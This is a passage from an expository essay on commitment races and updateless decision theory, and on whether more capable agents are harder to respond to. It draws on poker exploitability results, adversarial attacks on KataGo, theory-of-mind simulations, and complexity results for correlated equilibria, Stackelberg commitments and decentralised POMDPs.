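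Kokotajlo replied that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably behave like this, but he was not confident that the AI systems people actually build would. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, did not know how to turn the example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he could not solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like. Yudkowsky's method makes an unfair demand unprofitable, but someone who committed to demanding $6 before considering how the other player would respond will still demand it, and both will get nothing about one time in six.

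Another suggestion is that an agent should not simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, relied on this to argue that superintelligences would have little trouble with commitment races. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might at least prevent a small clash between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

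### When everyone gets smarter

Kokotajlo's argument does not depend on how intelligent the agents are. Soto's argument about scaling does. The difficulty of beating a human at Go stays the same as the computer improves, so a good enough computer will succeed. Beating a copy of oneself at Go is different, because any improvement also strengthens the copy. (Soto allows for a limit if Go has a winning strategy that some program could play.)

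He puts coordination without waste, meaning reaching an outcome that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, in the same class as playing against a copy. More capable agents can find more reliable ways to coordinate, but they can also find cleverer ways to cheat and take a larger share. This would mean that by choosing a policy, Alice avoids having to follow Bob's thoughts but still has to predict their results, which gets harder as he becomes more capable.

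Soto concedes that the means of coordinating might improve faster than the means of cheating, in which case agents of similar ability would eventually coordinate easily. He calls this an additional assumption, but the opposite would also be an assumption, and he offers no way to measure either rate. The shared coin in Chicken is also a counterexample to the broadest version of his claim, because greater intelligence gives neither driver a reason to deviate once both have accepted it. Reaching that point might still get harder. Soto put the chance at below 50 per cent that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

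### Policies that allow for learning

Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent fears information. On his account, Alice can learn whatever she likes and then react as her earlier self would have wanted. In Soto's bet, she can look at the coin, see that it went against her, and pay anyway. Knowledge can hurt her only if someone punishes her for having it, and Yudkowsky thinks anyone who did so would end up worse off.

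Soto agreed, and said he had caricatured the updateless agent to make the idea easier to follow. He meant that Alice must decide in advance which of her actions will depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may then clash. Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the idea that updateless agents must keep themselves ignorant, but it does not make policies easier to compare or improve a bad prior.

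StrivingForLegibility replied that updating is itself a policy, which an updateless agent can adopt wherever it helps. Soto accepted this too, but added that the agent cannot later change its mind about which way of updating looked best from its prior. Neither of them spelled out what happens if the best policy Alice can find is "work out what Bob will do, then best-respond". She then has to do all the work that choosing a policy was supposed to spare her, and against the opponents who set logic puzzles, her task is as hard as before. The reply therefore does not show that choosing a policy takes less work.

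The joint policy is aimed more directly at complexity, because Alice only has to be confident that Bob will do his part. Soto replied that she must think about Bob to gain this confidence, and that in a commitment race such thinking can look dangerous in advance. If all the agents start out fairly sure that the others will cooperate, or think it safe to find out, they will complete the handshake, which then meets the objection about complexity. Otherwise, some may commit first. Whether agents complete the handshake therefore depends on their priors, though Soto considered handshakes one of the likelier routes to success.

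### Acting on calculations but not on observations

Another commenter on Soto's post suggested treating what an agent observes differently from what it calculates. Alice would ignore her observations in the updateless way but act on the results of her calculations. She would then never have a reason to stop thinking, which would remove much of the pressure to race to commit. She would still pay in Soto's coin bet, but she would refuse if the bet were on a digit of π that she had calculated. The commenter accepted this loss because such bets seem rare.

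Demski had leaned toward the same view in 2019. To Demski, updatelessness about observations still seemed worth having and updatelessness about logic did not seem to make sense, but treating the two so differently was uncomfortable. Soto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between them. For example, if Alice reads a digit of π off a calculator, she has both observed a screen and learned the result of a calculation.

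The greater problem is that calculation is one of the main ways agents find out about each other. If Alice reads Bob's program and proves that he will go Straight, she learns this without observing his driving. If she acts on the proof, she swerves, and Bob gains from being provably stubborn. In the discussion under Demski's post, one commenter asked what a human should do in a game of Chicken against an agent with vastly more computing power, which can simulate the human and respond to what it finds. The commenter would go Straight, because the agent would foresee this and swerve. The powerful agent loses in the same way as the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor.

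An agent of this kind doesn't choose blindly, so the proposal answers that part of Demski's complaint. But an agent that learns about others mainly by calculation still has to do all the work of best-responding to them.

### Revising the prior

The remaining reply addresses Soto's point that every prior leaves something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish between being uncertain about a possibility and never having thought of it. A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An *open-minded* agent asks what probability it should have given the possibility if it had thought of it at the outset, then follows the policy that would have looked best under this corrected prior.

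They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Bob can predict Alice perfectly and she sees his move before making hers. She gets 0 if she goes Straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes Straight, and −10 if they crash. At first she thinks Bob is a normal driver who best-responds to her policy, so she plans to go Straight whatever he does and expects him to swerve. When he goes Straight instead, it occurs to her that he might be "crazy", meaning that he goes Straight whatever her policy is.

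If *c* is the probability she should have given to a crazy Bob, always going Straight has an expected payoff of −10*c*. Swerving when he goes Straight gives her −1 against either kind of Bob, so she should swerve if *c* is above 1/10. Suppose she settles on 1/2, on the principle that the two kinds should be treated as equally likely. Going Straight is then worth −5, and she swerves. His move only brought the possibility of a crazy Bob to her attention, and she has not treated it as evidence about which kind of driver he is.

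A normal Bob can exploit this by going Straight, because he foresees that Alice will then consider that he might be crazy, and swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that disregards a new possibility whenever considering it would make the agent exploitable in this way. This version of Alice keeps going Straight, and loses 10 points whenever Bob really is crazy. They show that no version can in general be both unexploitable and optimal by the standard of the corrected prior, and they prefer the exploitable one.

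Kokotajlo did not see how this would end commitment races, since a bully could still make a threat, wait for Alice to become aware of it and collect when she gave in. A defender of the proposal replied that it gives others an incentive to tell Alice only what she would have wanted to know at the start. That may be so, but the bully in the example still collects. Soto thought open-minded updatelessness leaves the trade-off in place but helps to explore which partial commitments look safest.

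Demski came to accept revising the prior in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), partly because a broad prior can stop an updateless agent from learning. Suppose Alice's prior includes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of refusing bets like Soto's. On Earth, the policy of paying is worth $450. If she gives Lizard World a probability of 50 per cent, she will refuse on Earth as long as the lizards offer more than $450. At 1 per cent they would have to offer more than $44,550, but a hypothetical reward can be that large. She may have lived on Earth for decades without meeting a lizard of this kind, but if she is strictly updateless, she won't give Lizard World any less weight when she chooses her policy.

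Demski considers a rule under which the agent takes every fact into account, but only after a delay. For example, Alice might always choose her policy using only what she knew at half her present age. She would then still pay in Soto's bet when the toss was recent. If the stranger came back every week to ask for another $100 over the same toss, she would eventually stop paying, whereas a strictly updateless agent would keep paying. Demski does not insist that rational agents must follow this rule, and leaves open whether some broad prior would let an ordinary updateless agent learn without it.

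The same post argues that, to plan for everything she might later believe, Alice would need a prior that contains all her possible later beliefs. Those may be as large as the prior, or larger, so they may not fit. If she revises the prior as she goes, she doesn't have to fit them in beforehand. She still has to compare policies again after each revision, and Macé and colleagues acknowledge that this may take more computation than staying closed-minded. They also point out that other agents may find an open-minded policy harder to simulate, which would make it less effective as a commitment.

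## Are more capable agents harder to respond to in practice?

Soto's argument about scaling assumes that Bob becomes harder to respond to as he becomes more capable. The worst-case theorems support this only for opponents designed to be difficult. It can be false for other opponents, most clearly in games where better reasoning leads everyone to the same answer.

### When better reasoning makes Bob easier to predict

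Suppose Alice and Bob each write down a number from 0 to 100, and each pays $1 for every point by which their number misses two-thirds of the other's. Two-thirds of Bob's number can't be more than 66.7, so Alice always does better to write 66.7 than anything higher. Game theorists call the higher numbers *dominated*. The same is true for Bob, and if each knows that the other will avoid these numbers, numbers above 44.4 are dominated too. Each further step of this reasoning lowers the maximum by a third, until only 0 is left.

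If Bob follows this argument to the end and expects Alice to do the same, he writes 0. She writes 0 too, and neither pays anything. If Bob is muddled, he might write any number. If he picks at random, Alice's best choice is 33.3, and she pays $16.67 on average.

Each extra level of reasoning also changes Bob's answer less. If he starts from 50 and takes two-thirds once for each level, he writes 50 at level 0, 33.3 at level 1, 0.9 at level 10 and almost 0 at level 20. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, two more levels always reverse his move.

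Alice can't predict Bob's number here just by knowing that he is intelligent. If he thinks she picks at random, he writes 33.3 however rational he is, so she needs to know what he believes about her as well as what he wants. In Chicken no move is dominated, so she can't predict anything about his choice by ruling out dominated moves.

Chess gives a different counterexample. A novice who plays a world champion can be almost certain of losing, but she can't foresee the champion's moves. If she could, she could play as well as the champion. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above her opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent, and calculating this doesn't require knowing what moves either will make. Knowing the expected score is enough for the novice to turn down a bet on the game, but it doesn't help her choose a move.

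In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Alice gains nothing by studying an opponent who plays perfectly. If Bob tosses a fair coin in Matching Pennies, every policy earns Alice the same on average. More generally, if Bob plays perfectly, any policy that guarantees Alice the best worst-case result is a best response to him. Any difficulty in finding such a policy comes from the game rather than from Bob.

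Whether Bob is hard to respond to therefore depends on how much Alice could gain by studying him and how much work that would take. Researchers have measured both in poker.

### Exact best responses in poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ possible states. A computer that examined three billion a second would need ten years to visit them all. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to compute an exact best response without visiting every state.

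The basic method works backwards from the end of the game. At each point, Alice uses Bob's policy to work out how likely he is to hold each possible hand, then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Johanson and colleagues avoided most of the work by organising the calculation around what both players can see. Except that Bob can't hold Alice's cards, his likely hands don't depend on which of up to 1,326 hands she has, so the program looks up his policy once and reuses the result. It also treats hands as the same if they differ only in equivalent suits. The remaining work splits into 24,570 separate pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

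The program does the same calculation whether Bob always raises or plays a strategy that took months to compute. His thinking matters only when the program looks up what he would do. If he needed a minute to make each decision, the lookups would take far too long, but the competition programs had computed their strategies in advance.

The table shows how much several strategies lose to a best response, in thousandths of a big blind (the largest forced bet) per game. The last four are programs from a 2010 computer poker competition.

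| Strategy | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|
| Always raise | 3,698 |
| Always call | 1,163 |
| Always fold | 750 |
| Littlerock | 422 |
| PULPO | 399 |
| Rockhopper | 300 |
| Hyperborean | 135 |

Against a best response, the four serious programs lose much less than the trivial ones, but each still loses more than the 50 per game that a strong professional aims to win. A program's success against other programs is a poor guide to how much a best response would win from it. Rockhopper ranked first in the competition and very narrowly beat Hyperborean, but a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO won a separate event for taking the most from weak opponents.

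More computation did not always make a program harder to exploit either. The programs solve a simplified version of poker and use the solution in the real game. As Johanson and colleagues ran one such calculation for longer, the resulting strategy at first became harder to exploit in the real game, then slowly became easier, even though it kept improving in the simplified game.

All these losses assume that Alice knows Bob's complete strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary who didn't know it would be unlikely to win even 135 per game from the best program.

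Alice could also ignore Bob and play an equilibrium strategy, which is safe against anyone in a zero-sum game. But if Bob always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, she breaks even on average when she could win every round. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured this shortfall by matching a near-perfect player against a weak one in two small games. The near-perfect player won 87 per cent of the possible reward in Liar's Dice, but only 30 per cent in a simple form of poker.

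### Learned responses in chess and Go

Chess and Go are too large for Alice to calculate a best response exactly. If Bob's policy is fixed, however, he is part of her environment, and she can train a program by trial and error to win as much as possible against him. Timbers and colleagues did this with 68 of Google's specialised AI chips running for a day. Their method is much slower than exact calculation in small games. It took 150 seconds in the simple poker game, compared with 30 millionths of a second.

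Timbers and colleagues tried it on chess and Go programs they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. In chess, the attacker learned to exploit an early version of the program but none of the versions with at least twice as much training. This seems to support the view that capable opponents are harder to respond to, but they suspected the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions may have had weaknesses it did not find.

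In Go, the attacker learned to beat the program however far ahead the program looked, but training the attacker took significantly longer when the program looked further ahead. The attack relied on a scoring technicality. Human players would have removed the stones that had no chance of survival and awarded the game to the program.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could give KataGo's neural network any position and see what it recommended, but they couldn't inspect its weights. KataGo did not change during the attack. The attacker started with a random network and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

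Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so they trained another attacker against the corrected program. This second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

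KataGo can search ahead before it moves, and the amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it considers. With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the second attacker still won 97 per cent of games. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but it took about 2,400 times as much to lower the attacker's win rate by 25 percentage points. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

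The attacker did not need an accurate model of how KataGo chooses its moves. It planned ahead by using KataGo's network to predict each reply, ignoring the search that KataGo would do before choosing. Wang and colleagues also tried a version that reproduced the search in full, which multiplied the computation by the number of visits. This did not improve the strongest attacker's results against a KataGo with up to 128 visits, but it did help a weaker attacker, and there were signs that it would help against a KataGo that searched much more. Even so, the model without search was enough to beat KataGo nearly every time at 4,096 visits. This is strong evidence that Alice need not retrace Bob's reasoning to find a good response.

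Amateurs beat the attackers, so an observer who also knew that KataGo beats professionals would confidently predict that KataGo would win, and would be wrong. KataGo's own estimate is wrong too. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

Capability did not determine which versions of KataGo were vulnerable. The attack that beat the latest version also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier, weaker one.

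A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a highly ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games. As with the logic puzzles, the response was hard to find but easy to carry out.

Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Go is also zero-sum, so their results do not show how hard it is to find a good response to a capable agent that Alice could cooperate with.

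### Opponents that adapt

KataGo's developers responded to the attack by training the program on positions in which a ring was forming. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against the retrained version, even when that version used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three better defences would hold. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for more than a year by then. For the second, they trained an attacker and then retrained the defender to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

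New attackers beat all three. The transformer program, which played at about the level of top professionals, lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained ring attack. The table gives the results whose training compute is easiest to compare.

| Victim | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with the passing rule | 4,096 | 96% | 14% |
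| KataGo at the end of 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Arms-race program, new attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Arms-race program, final attacker from the race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The attack on KataGo from 2023 was of a new kind, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily learn to defend against the ring, but the programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

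The defences helped somewhat. The new attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. The arms-race program also usually beat every attacker it had already met, given at least 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues concluded that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack, and that the difficulty lies in defending against the next one.

Alice's position is therefore much worse if Bob can learn from his defeats. If he is fixed, she can practise against a copy of him for as long as she likes and then use the same trick forever, but if he adapts, she has to search for a new one. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Bob still has to lose some games first and notice why he lost. Tseng and colleagues suggest a victim that updates during the attack as a possible defence, but they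 did not test one.

An opponent may therefore be hard to exploit in large part because it can change its strategy, which does not require great skill. Experiments on players who model each other's thinking support this.

### What each extra level of modelling gains

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for reasoning about what others think. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated players with different levels of theory of mind, which correspond roughly to the levels described earlier for Matching Pennies.

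Suppose Alice and Bob are playing rock-paper-scissors, and both have mostly played rock so far. At level 0, Alice expects Bob to repeat himself, so she plays paper. At level 1, she thinks he expects rock from her and will play paper, so she plays scissors. At level 2, she thinks he expects paper from her and will play scissors, so she plays rock. The players also learn by tracking how accurate their predictions at each level have been. A level-2 player will act like a level-1 player if level-1 predictions have been more accurate. The *learning speed*, a setting between 0 and 1, controls how much weight a player gives to recent rounds.

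De Weerd and colleagues matched each player with an opponent one level below it. They used rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a bidding game in which each player has five tokens and can use each once. The table gives the results for the original rock-paper-scissors and the bidding game.

| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Bidding game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 against level 0 | Level 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Level 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
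| Level 2 against level 1 | Level 2 has a slightly smaller advantage | Level 2 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| Level 3 against level 2 | Level 3 has a small advantage, and sometimes loses | Level 3 has almost no advantage |
| Level 4 against level 3 | The faster learner wins | Level 4 has no advantage |

Level 3 may have gained little partly because rock-paper-scissors has so few moves. At level 3, Alice would play paper again, as she did at level 0. But this can't be the whole reason, because level 3 also gained little in a five-move version where each move still has exactly one winning reply.

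De Weerd and colleagues trace the result to the level-2 player's repeated changes of strategy, which give the level-3 player trouble. When the level-3 player outguesses it, the level-2 player's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to simple play. The level-3 player drops to a lower level to exploit this. The level-2 player can predict that, so it recovers and the cycle repeats.

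These players always chose the move with the highest expected payoff, which made them easier to predict. In the other five-move version, every move has two winning replies and a player may have no reason to prefer one of them, so modelling the opponent was less useful. In earlier simulations, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, found that the best average score of a level-1 player against a level-0 player fell from 0.9 in the original game to 0.3 in this version, on a scale from −1 to 1. A shallow Bob can therefore protect himself by not always choosing the move that looks best.

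In simple games, a player also seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past moves than from modelling the opponent's mind. In the bidding game, however, modelling gave benefits that memory did not.

People show a similar limit. In one experiment that de Weerd and colleagues describe, people looked for an object in one of four boxes, three labelled A and one labelled B. They tended to avoid B, apparently because they thought whoever hid the object would expect them to look there first. Children between six and eight struggle with this kind of reasoning, and even adults do it only to a limited depth. This fits the simulations, but people may stop because they find further levels too difficult rather than because those levels wouldn't help.

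If the pattern holds more widely, Alice does not have to add a level every time Bob does. Once she can model him at level 2, she may gain more by learning faster than by adding levels. But the simulations cover only zero-sum games and one design of player, with every level built the same way. A more capable Bob might reason in a way that none of Alice's levels describe. Kang's experiment with language models doesn't show whether stronger agents are harder to predict, because the model played only copies of itself.

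### Being predictable on purpose

In Chicken, unlike in the cases so far, Bob may have a good reason to help Alice predict him. Suppose they have agreed to let a coin decide who goes Straight. Alice should still swerve only if Bob's chance of going Straight is above 3/4. If she is only 60 per cent sure that he will keep to the agreement, her best choice is to go Straight whatever the coin shows. Bob can then get at most 1, by swerving, when the agreement would have given him 3.

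Bob loses those two points even if he was always going to follow the coin, because Alice could not tell. If he is a program that reconsiders the whole situation before every move, she may not be able to tell whether he will ever decide to cheat. He would do better as what StrivingForLegibility calls a legible program, such as a short one that simply follows the coin.

Bob can do this without becoming less intelligent. He can use all his ability to choose a route and control the car, as long as a simple rule decides who gives way. He can even know things that the rule ignores, as Demski's policy-selecting agent does when it learns that the opaque box is full and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

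Greater capability could therefore make Bob easier to respond to, because he has more ways to make his reasoning predictable and better understands why that matters. Whether he does so depends on the game. In Matching Pennies, Bob loses every round if Alice can predict him, so he should randomise and hide any remaining patterns. Openness can also be risky when the players' interests partly overlap. A cautious partner would want the kind of access that let Wang and colleagues test KataGo's responses, but they used that access to find a way to beat the program.

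Bob can also exploit Alice by making himself predictable, like the driver who throws away his steering wheel. Alice can easily find her best response, but it gives her 1 and him 5.

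## Is searching over policies cheaper than computing a best response?

If Bob has thrown away his steering wheel, Alice can easily find her best response. She might have done better by choosing a good policy before he acted, but she would have had to search through a very large number of policies to find it.

In ten rounds of Chicken, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who reacts only to the other's past moves has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible histories, and the player can choose either of two moves after each. The two players therefore have 2²⁰⁴⁶ pairs of policies, too many for any computer to go through one by one.

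But Alice rarely needs to. Against the retaliator, she could work out her best move in each situation separately, so ten short calculations gave her the best of all those policies. A joint policy can be even easier to find. If the aim is to maximise the total payoff, it is enough to check the four cells of the Chicken table. The highest total is 6, which the drivers get when exactly one of them goes Straight, so any joint policy that achieves this in every round is optimal. If they take turns going Straight, each collects 30 over ten rounds.

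The number of policies is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes to search them. The search takes far less computation when the choices that make up a policy can be made one at a time than when each choice depends on all the others.

### One round, with the payoffs in a table

Suppose Alice and Bob play a game once, each choosing from 100 moves, and a table lists the payoffs for all 10,000 combinations. If Alice knows the probability of each of Bob's moves, she can find her best response by calculating the average payoff of each of her moves, which takes 10,000 multiplications. She can find the best joint outcome by scanning the 10,000 cells. The two tasks take about the same amount of computation, but she needs Bob's policy to find her best response and, if his interests count, his payoffs to find the best joint outcome.

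She can't tell from scanning the table whether Bob will do his part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, but each player gains by abandoning it. She may therefore want the best joint policy that nobody has a reason to abandon.

One version of this is a *correlated equilibrium*. A mediator draws a cell of the table at random, using probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only their own move. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. In Chicken, let *a* be the probability that only Alice goes Straight, *b* that only Bob does, *c* that both swerve and *d* that they crash. Then:

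- Alice obeys "Straight" if 5*a* is at least 2*a* + *d*, so 3*a* must be at least *d*.
- Alice obeys "Swerve" if *b* + 2*c* is at least 5*c*, so *b* must be at least 3*c*.
- Bob's two conditions are the same with *a* and *b* exchanged.

The total payoff is 6*a* + 6*b* + 4*c*. The shared coin, with *a* = *b* = 1/2, meets all four conditions and reaches the maximum of 6.

The total and the conditions involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so finding the best values is a *linear programming* problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. With 100 moves each, there are 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 obedience conditions, which is manageable. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, used this to show that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a game has a correlated equilibrium that gives every player at least a given amount *r*.

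They also proved that the same question about Nash equilibria is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise separately, so the probability of each cell is one player's probability times the other's, which makes the conditions nonlinear. The conditions would be linear again if Alice knew which moves each player sometimes uses. But she would have to find the right subset of moves for each player, and 100 moves have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets.

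Gilboa and Zemel's proof turns an NP-complete problem into a game. The problem is to decide whether a network of people contains *k* people who are all friends with one another. In the game, each player either names a person or guesses whom the other player will name. If both name people, each player gets a payoff of about 1 when the people named are friends or the same person, and nothing otherwise. A correct guess gives the guesser *k* and the other player a large loss.

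Suppose *k* is 3. If Bob names only two people, he names one of them at least half the time, and Alice can earn at least 1.5 by guessing that person. To avoid this, each player must spread their choices over at least three people, and they keep earning 1 only if those people are all friends with one another. The game has an equilibrium with a high enough payoff exactly when the network contains such a group.

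Finding any Nash equilibrium, however bad, may be somewhat easier, because every finite game has one. Halpern reports that this problem is PPAD-complete. Researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time but are easier than NP-complete ones.

Complexity theory therefore gives some support to StrivingForLegibility's preference for shared signals, because the best joint policy with a mediator is much easier to compute than the best pair of separate policies in equilibrium. Neither is easier to compute than a best response to Bob when Alice already knows his probabilities.

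### Committing to a policy

Alice may also want to choose a policy that Bob will see and respond to. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, with Alice as the leader and Bob as the follower. Suppose Alice employs Bob. She can check his work or trust him, and he can work or shirk. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob: Work | Bob: Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Check** | 3, 2 | 1, 0 |
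| **Alice: Trust** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |

If they choose at the same time, the only equilibrium has Alice checking a third of the time and Bob working half the time, which gives her an average payoff of 2. She cannot count on him to work every time, because if she did, she would stop checking and he would start to shirk.

Now suppose she can commit to checking with probability *c*, and that Bob knows *c* but not whether she will check today. He gets 2 from working and 3(1 − *c*) from shirking, so he works if *c* is at least 1/3. She gets 4 − *c* when he works, so her best choice is *c* = 1/3, which gives her 3.67, assuming that Bob works when he is indifferent. She would get 3 by always checking and 0 by always trusting.

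The same method works for larger tables. For each of Bob's moves, Alice finds the probabilities that serve her best among those that make this move his best response. Each of these problems is a linear program, so if Bob has 100 moves, she solves 100 of them and takes the best answer. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this method finds the optimal commitment in a two-player table game in polynomial time. Choosing a policy is therefore easier than finding a good Nash equilibrium, even though it takes Bob's reaction into account.

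Finding Alice's best policy becomes NP-hard if she is unsure which of several types of Bob she faces, or if there is a third player. Suppose a fraction *q* of Bobs get only 1 from working, so they work only if she checks at least two-thirds of the time. If she checks two-thirds of the time, every Bob works and she gets 3.33. If she checks a third of the time, those Bobs shirk and she averages 3.67 − 3.33*q*. She should therefore check two-thirds of the time when *q* is above 1/10.

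This case is easy because the types can be ranked by how tempted they are. In general, each type may respond differently, and the obvious method is to try every combination of responses. With thirty types and two moves each, there are over a billion combinations. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the problem to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

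### When the players see different things

In these games, both players know everything relevant except each other's moves or types. Joint policies lose their advantage when each player makes private observations over several rounds, even if the players want exactly the same thing.

Suppose Alice and Bob share the winnings in the two-player tiger game, where each player has three moves and hears one of two growls in each round. If Bob follows a fixed policy with four internal states, Alice can treat his state as one more hidden fact about the world. She then faces an ordinary POMDP, a planning problem for one agent with imperfect observations. It has eight hidden states, because the tiger has two possible positions and Bob has four internal states.

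Over four rounds, she can face 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 combinations of her own past moves and growls. She works backwards from the last round, picking the best of three moves for each combination. The number of combinations grows sixfold with each extra round, so the problem is not easy, but she can settle the choices one at a time.

Now suppose she wants the best joint policy. Each player can hear 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different sequences of growls before a move, so each has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 deterministic policies, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Working backwards no longer finds the best moves, because whether Alice should open a door after two growls from the left depends on what Bob will do after each sequence he may have heard, and his best move after each of those depends in turn on her policy.

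She could fix Bob's policy and find her best response, then fix hers and find his, and so on. The shared payoff never falls, but it may stop rising before reaching its maximum. Suppose two players get 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If they start at B, each is already best-responding to the other, so neither switches to A.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They call the joint problem a decentralised POMDP. Their results, and the earlier ones they build on, hold when there are fewer rounds than states.

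| Task | Complexity | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| One agent with imperfect observations | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Certainly more than polynomial, probably doubly exponential |

Computing a best response to a fixed finite-state Bob belongs in the middle row. In general, it can't be easier than solving an ordinary POMDP, because that is the problem Alice faces if Bob does nothing.

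NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. It contains the problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. For a decentralised POMDP, the proof is the joint policy, written out with an entry for every history each player might meet. NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve, so this result, unlike those about NP and PSPACE, does not rest on an unproved belief.

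Doubly exponential time grows far faster than exponential time. For an input of size 5, 2⁵ is 32 and 2 to the power 32 is about 4.3 billion. For an input of size 10, 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and 2 to the power 1,024 has 309 digits.

Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles of a few types, following rules about which types may go side by side or one above the other. The game picks two squares of the grid at random, possibly the same one, and shows one to Alice and the other to Bob. Each then names a tile. They lose a point if they were shown the same square and named different tiles, if their squares touch and their tiles don't fit, or if Alice was shown the top-left corner and didn't name the tile required there. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid.

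The game stays small even when the grid is huge. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid has over a million squares, but 40 random bits are enough to pick two of them, and the game needs only one round per bit before the players name their tiles.

If Alice knows which tile Bob would name for every square, her best response is easy to compute because she can treat each square separately. She looks up the tiles Bob would name for the square she sees, the square to its right and the square below, and picks the tile that breaks the fewest rules. To find a joint policy that never loses, she has to solve the whole puzzle, because each tile limits which tiles can go next to it, and those tiles limit their own neighbours. Her best response is easy only because someone has already found Bob's tiling. If that tiling has no pattern, his policy needs a table with over a million entries.

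The problem remains just as hard for three or more agents whose observations together reveal the whole state. Bernstein and colleagues proved this by adding a third agent who sees the whole state but cannot act, so the two agents who do act still lack that information.

An agent on its own can summarise everything it has heard in one set of probabilities and choose its move from those. In the joint problem, Alice and Bob have different evidence and neither knows what the other has heard, so they have no common belief to plan from.

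If the two agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they would have the same evidence and could hold the same belief. A single planner could then use that belief to choose both agents' moves, so the problem would again be an ordinary POMDP. In the tiger game, this planner would choose among nine pairs of moves each round and learn from two growls instead of one.

More limited communication may not help. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) studied several classes of these problems, ranging from P to NEXP in complexity, and found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity of each class unchanged. If two robots can't push a box while they talk, for example, they also have to decide when to talk and what to do between messages. Goldman and Zilberstein did find useful classes that can be solved in polynomial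 time, in which the agents work towards a definite goal.

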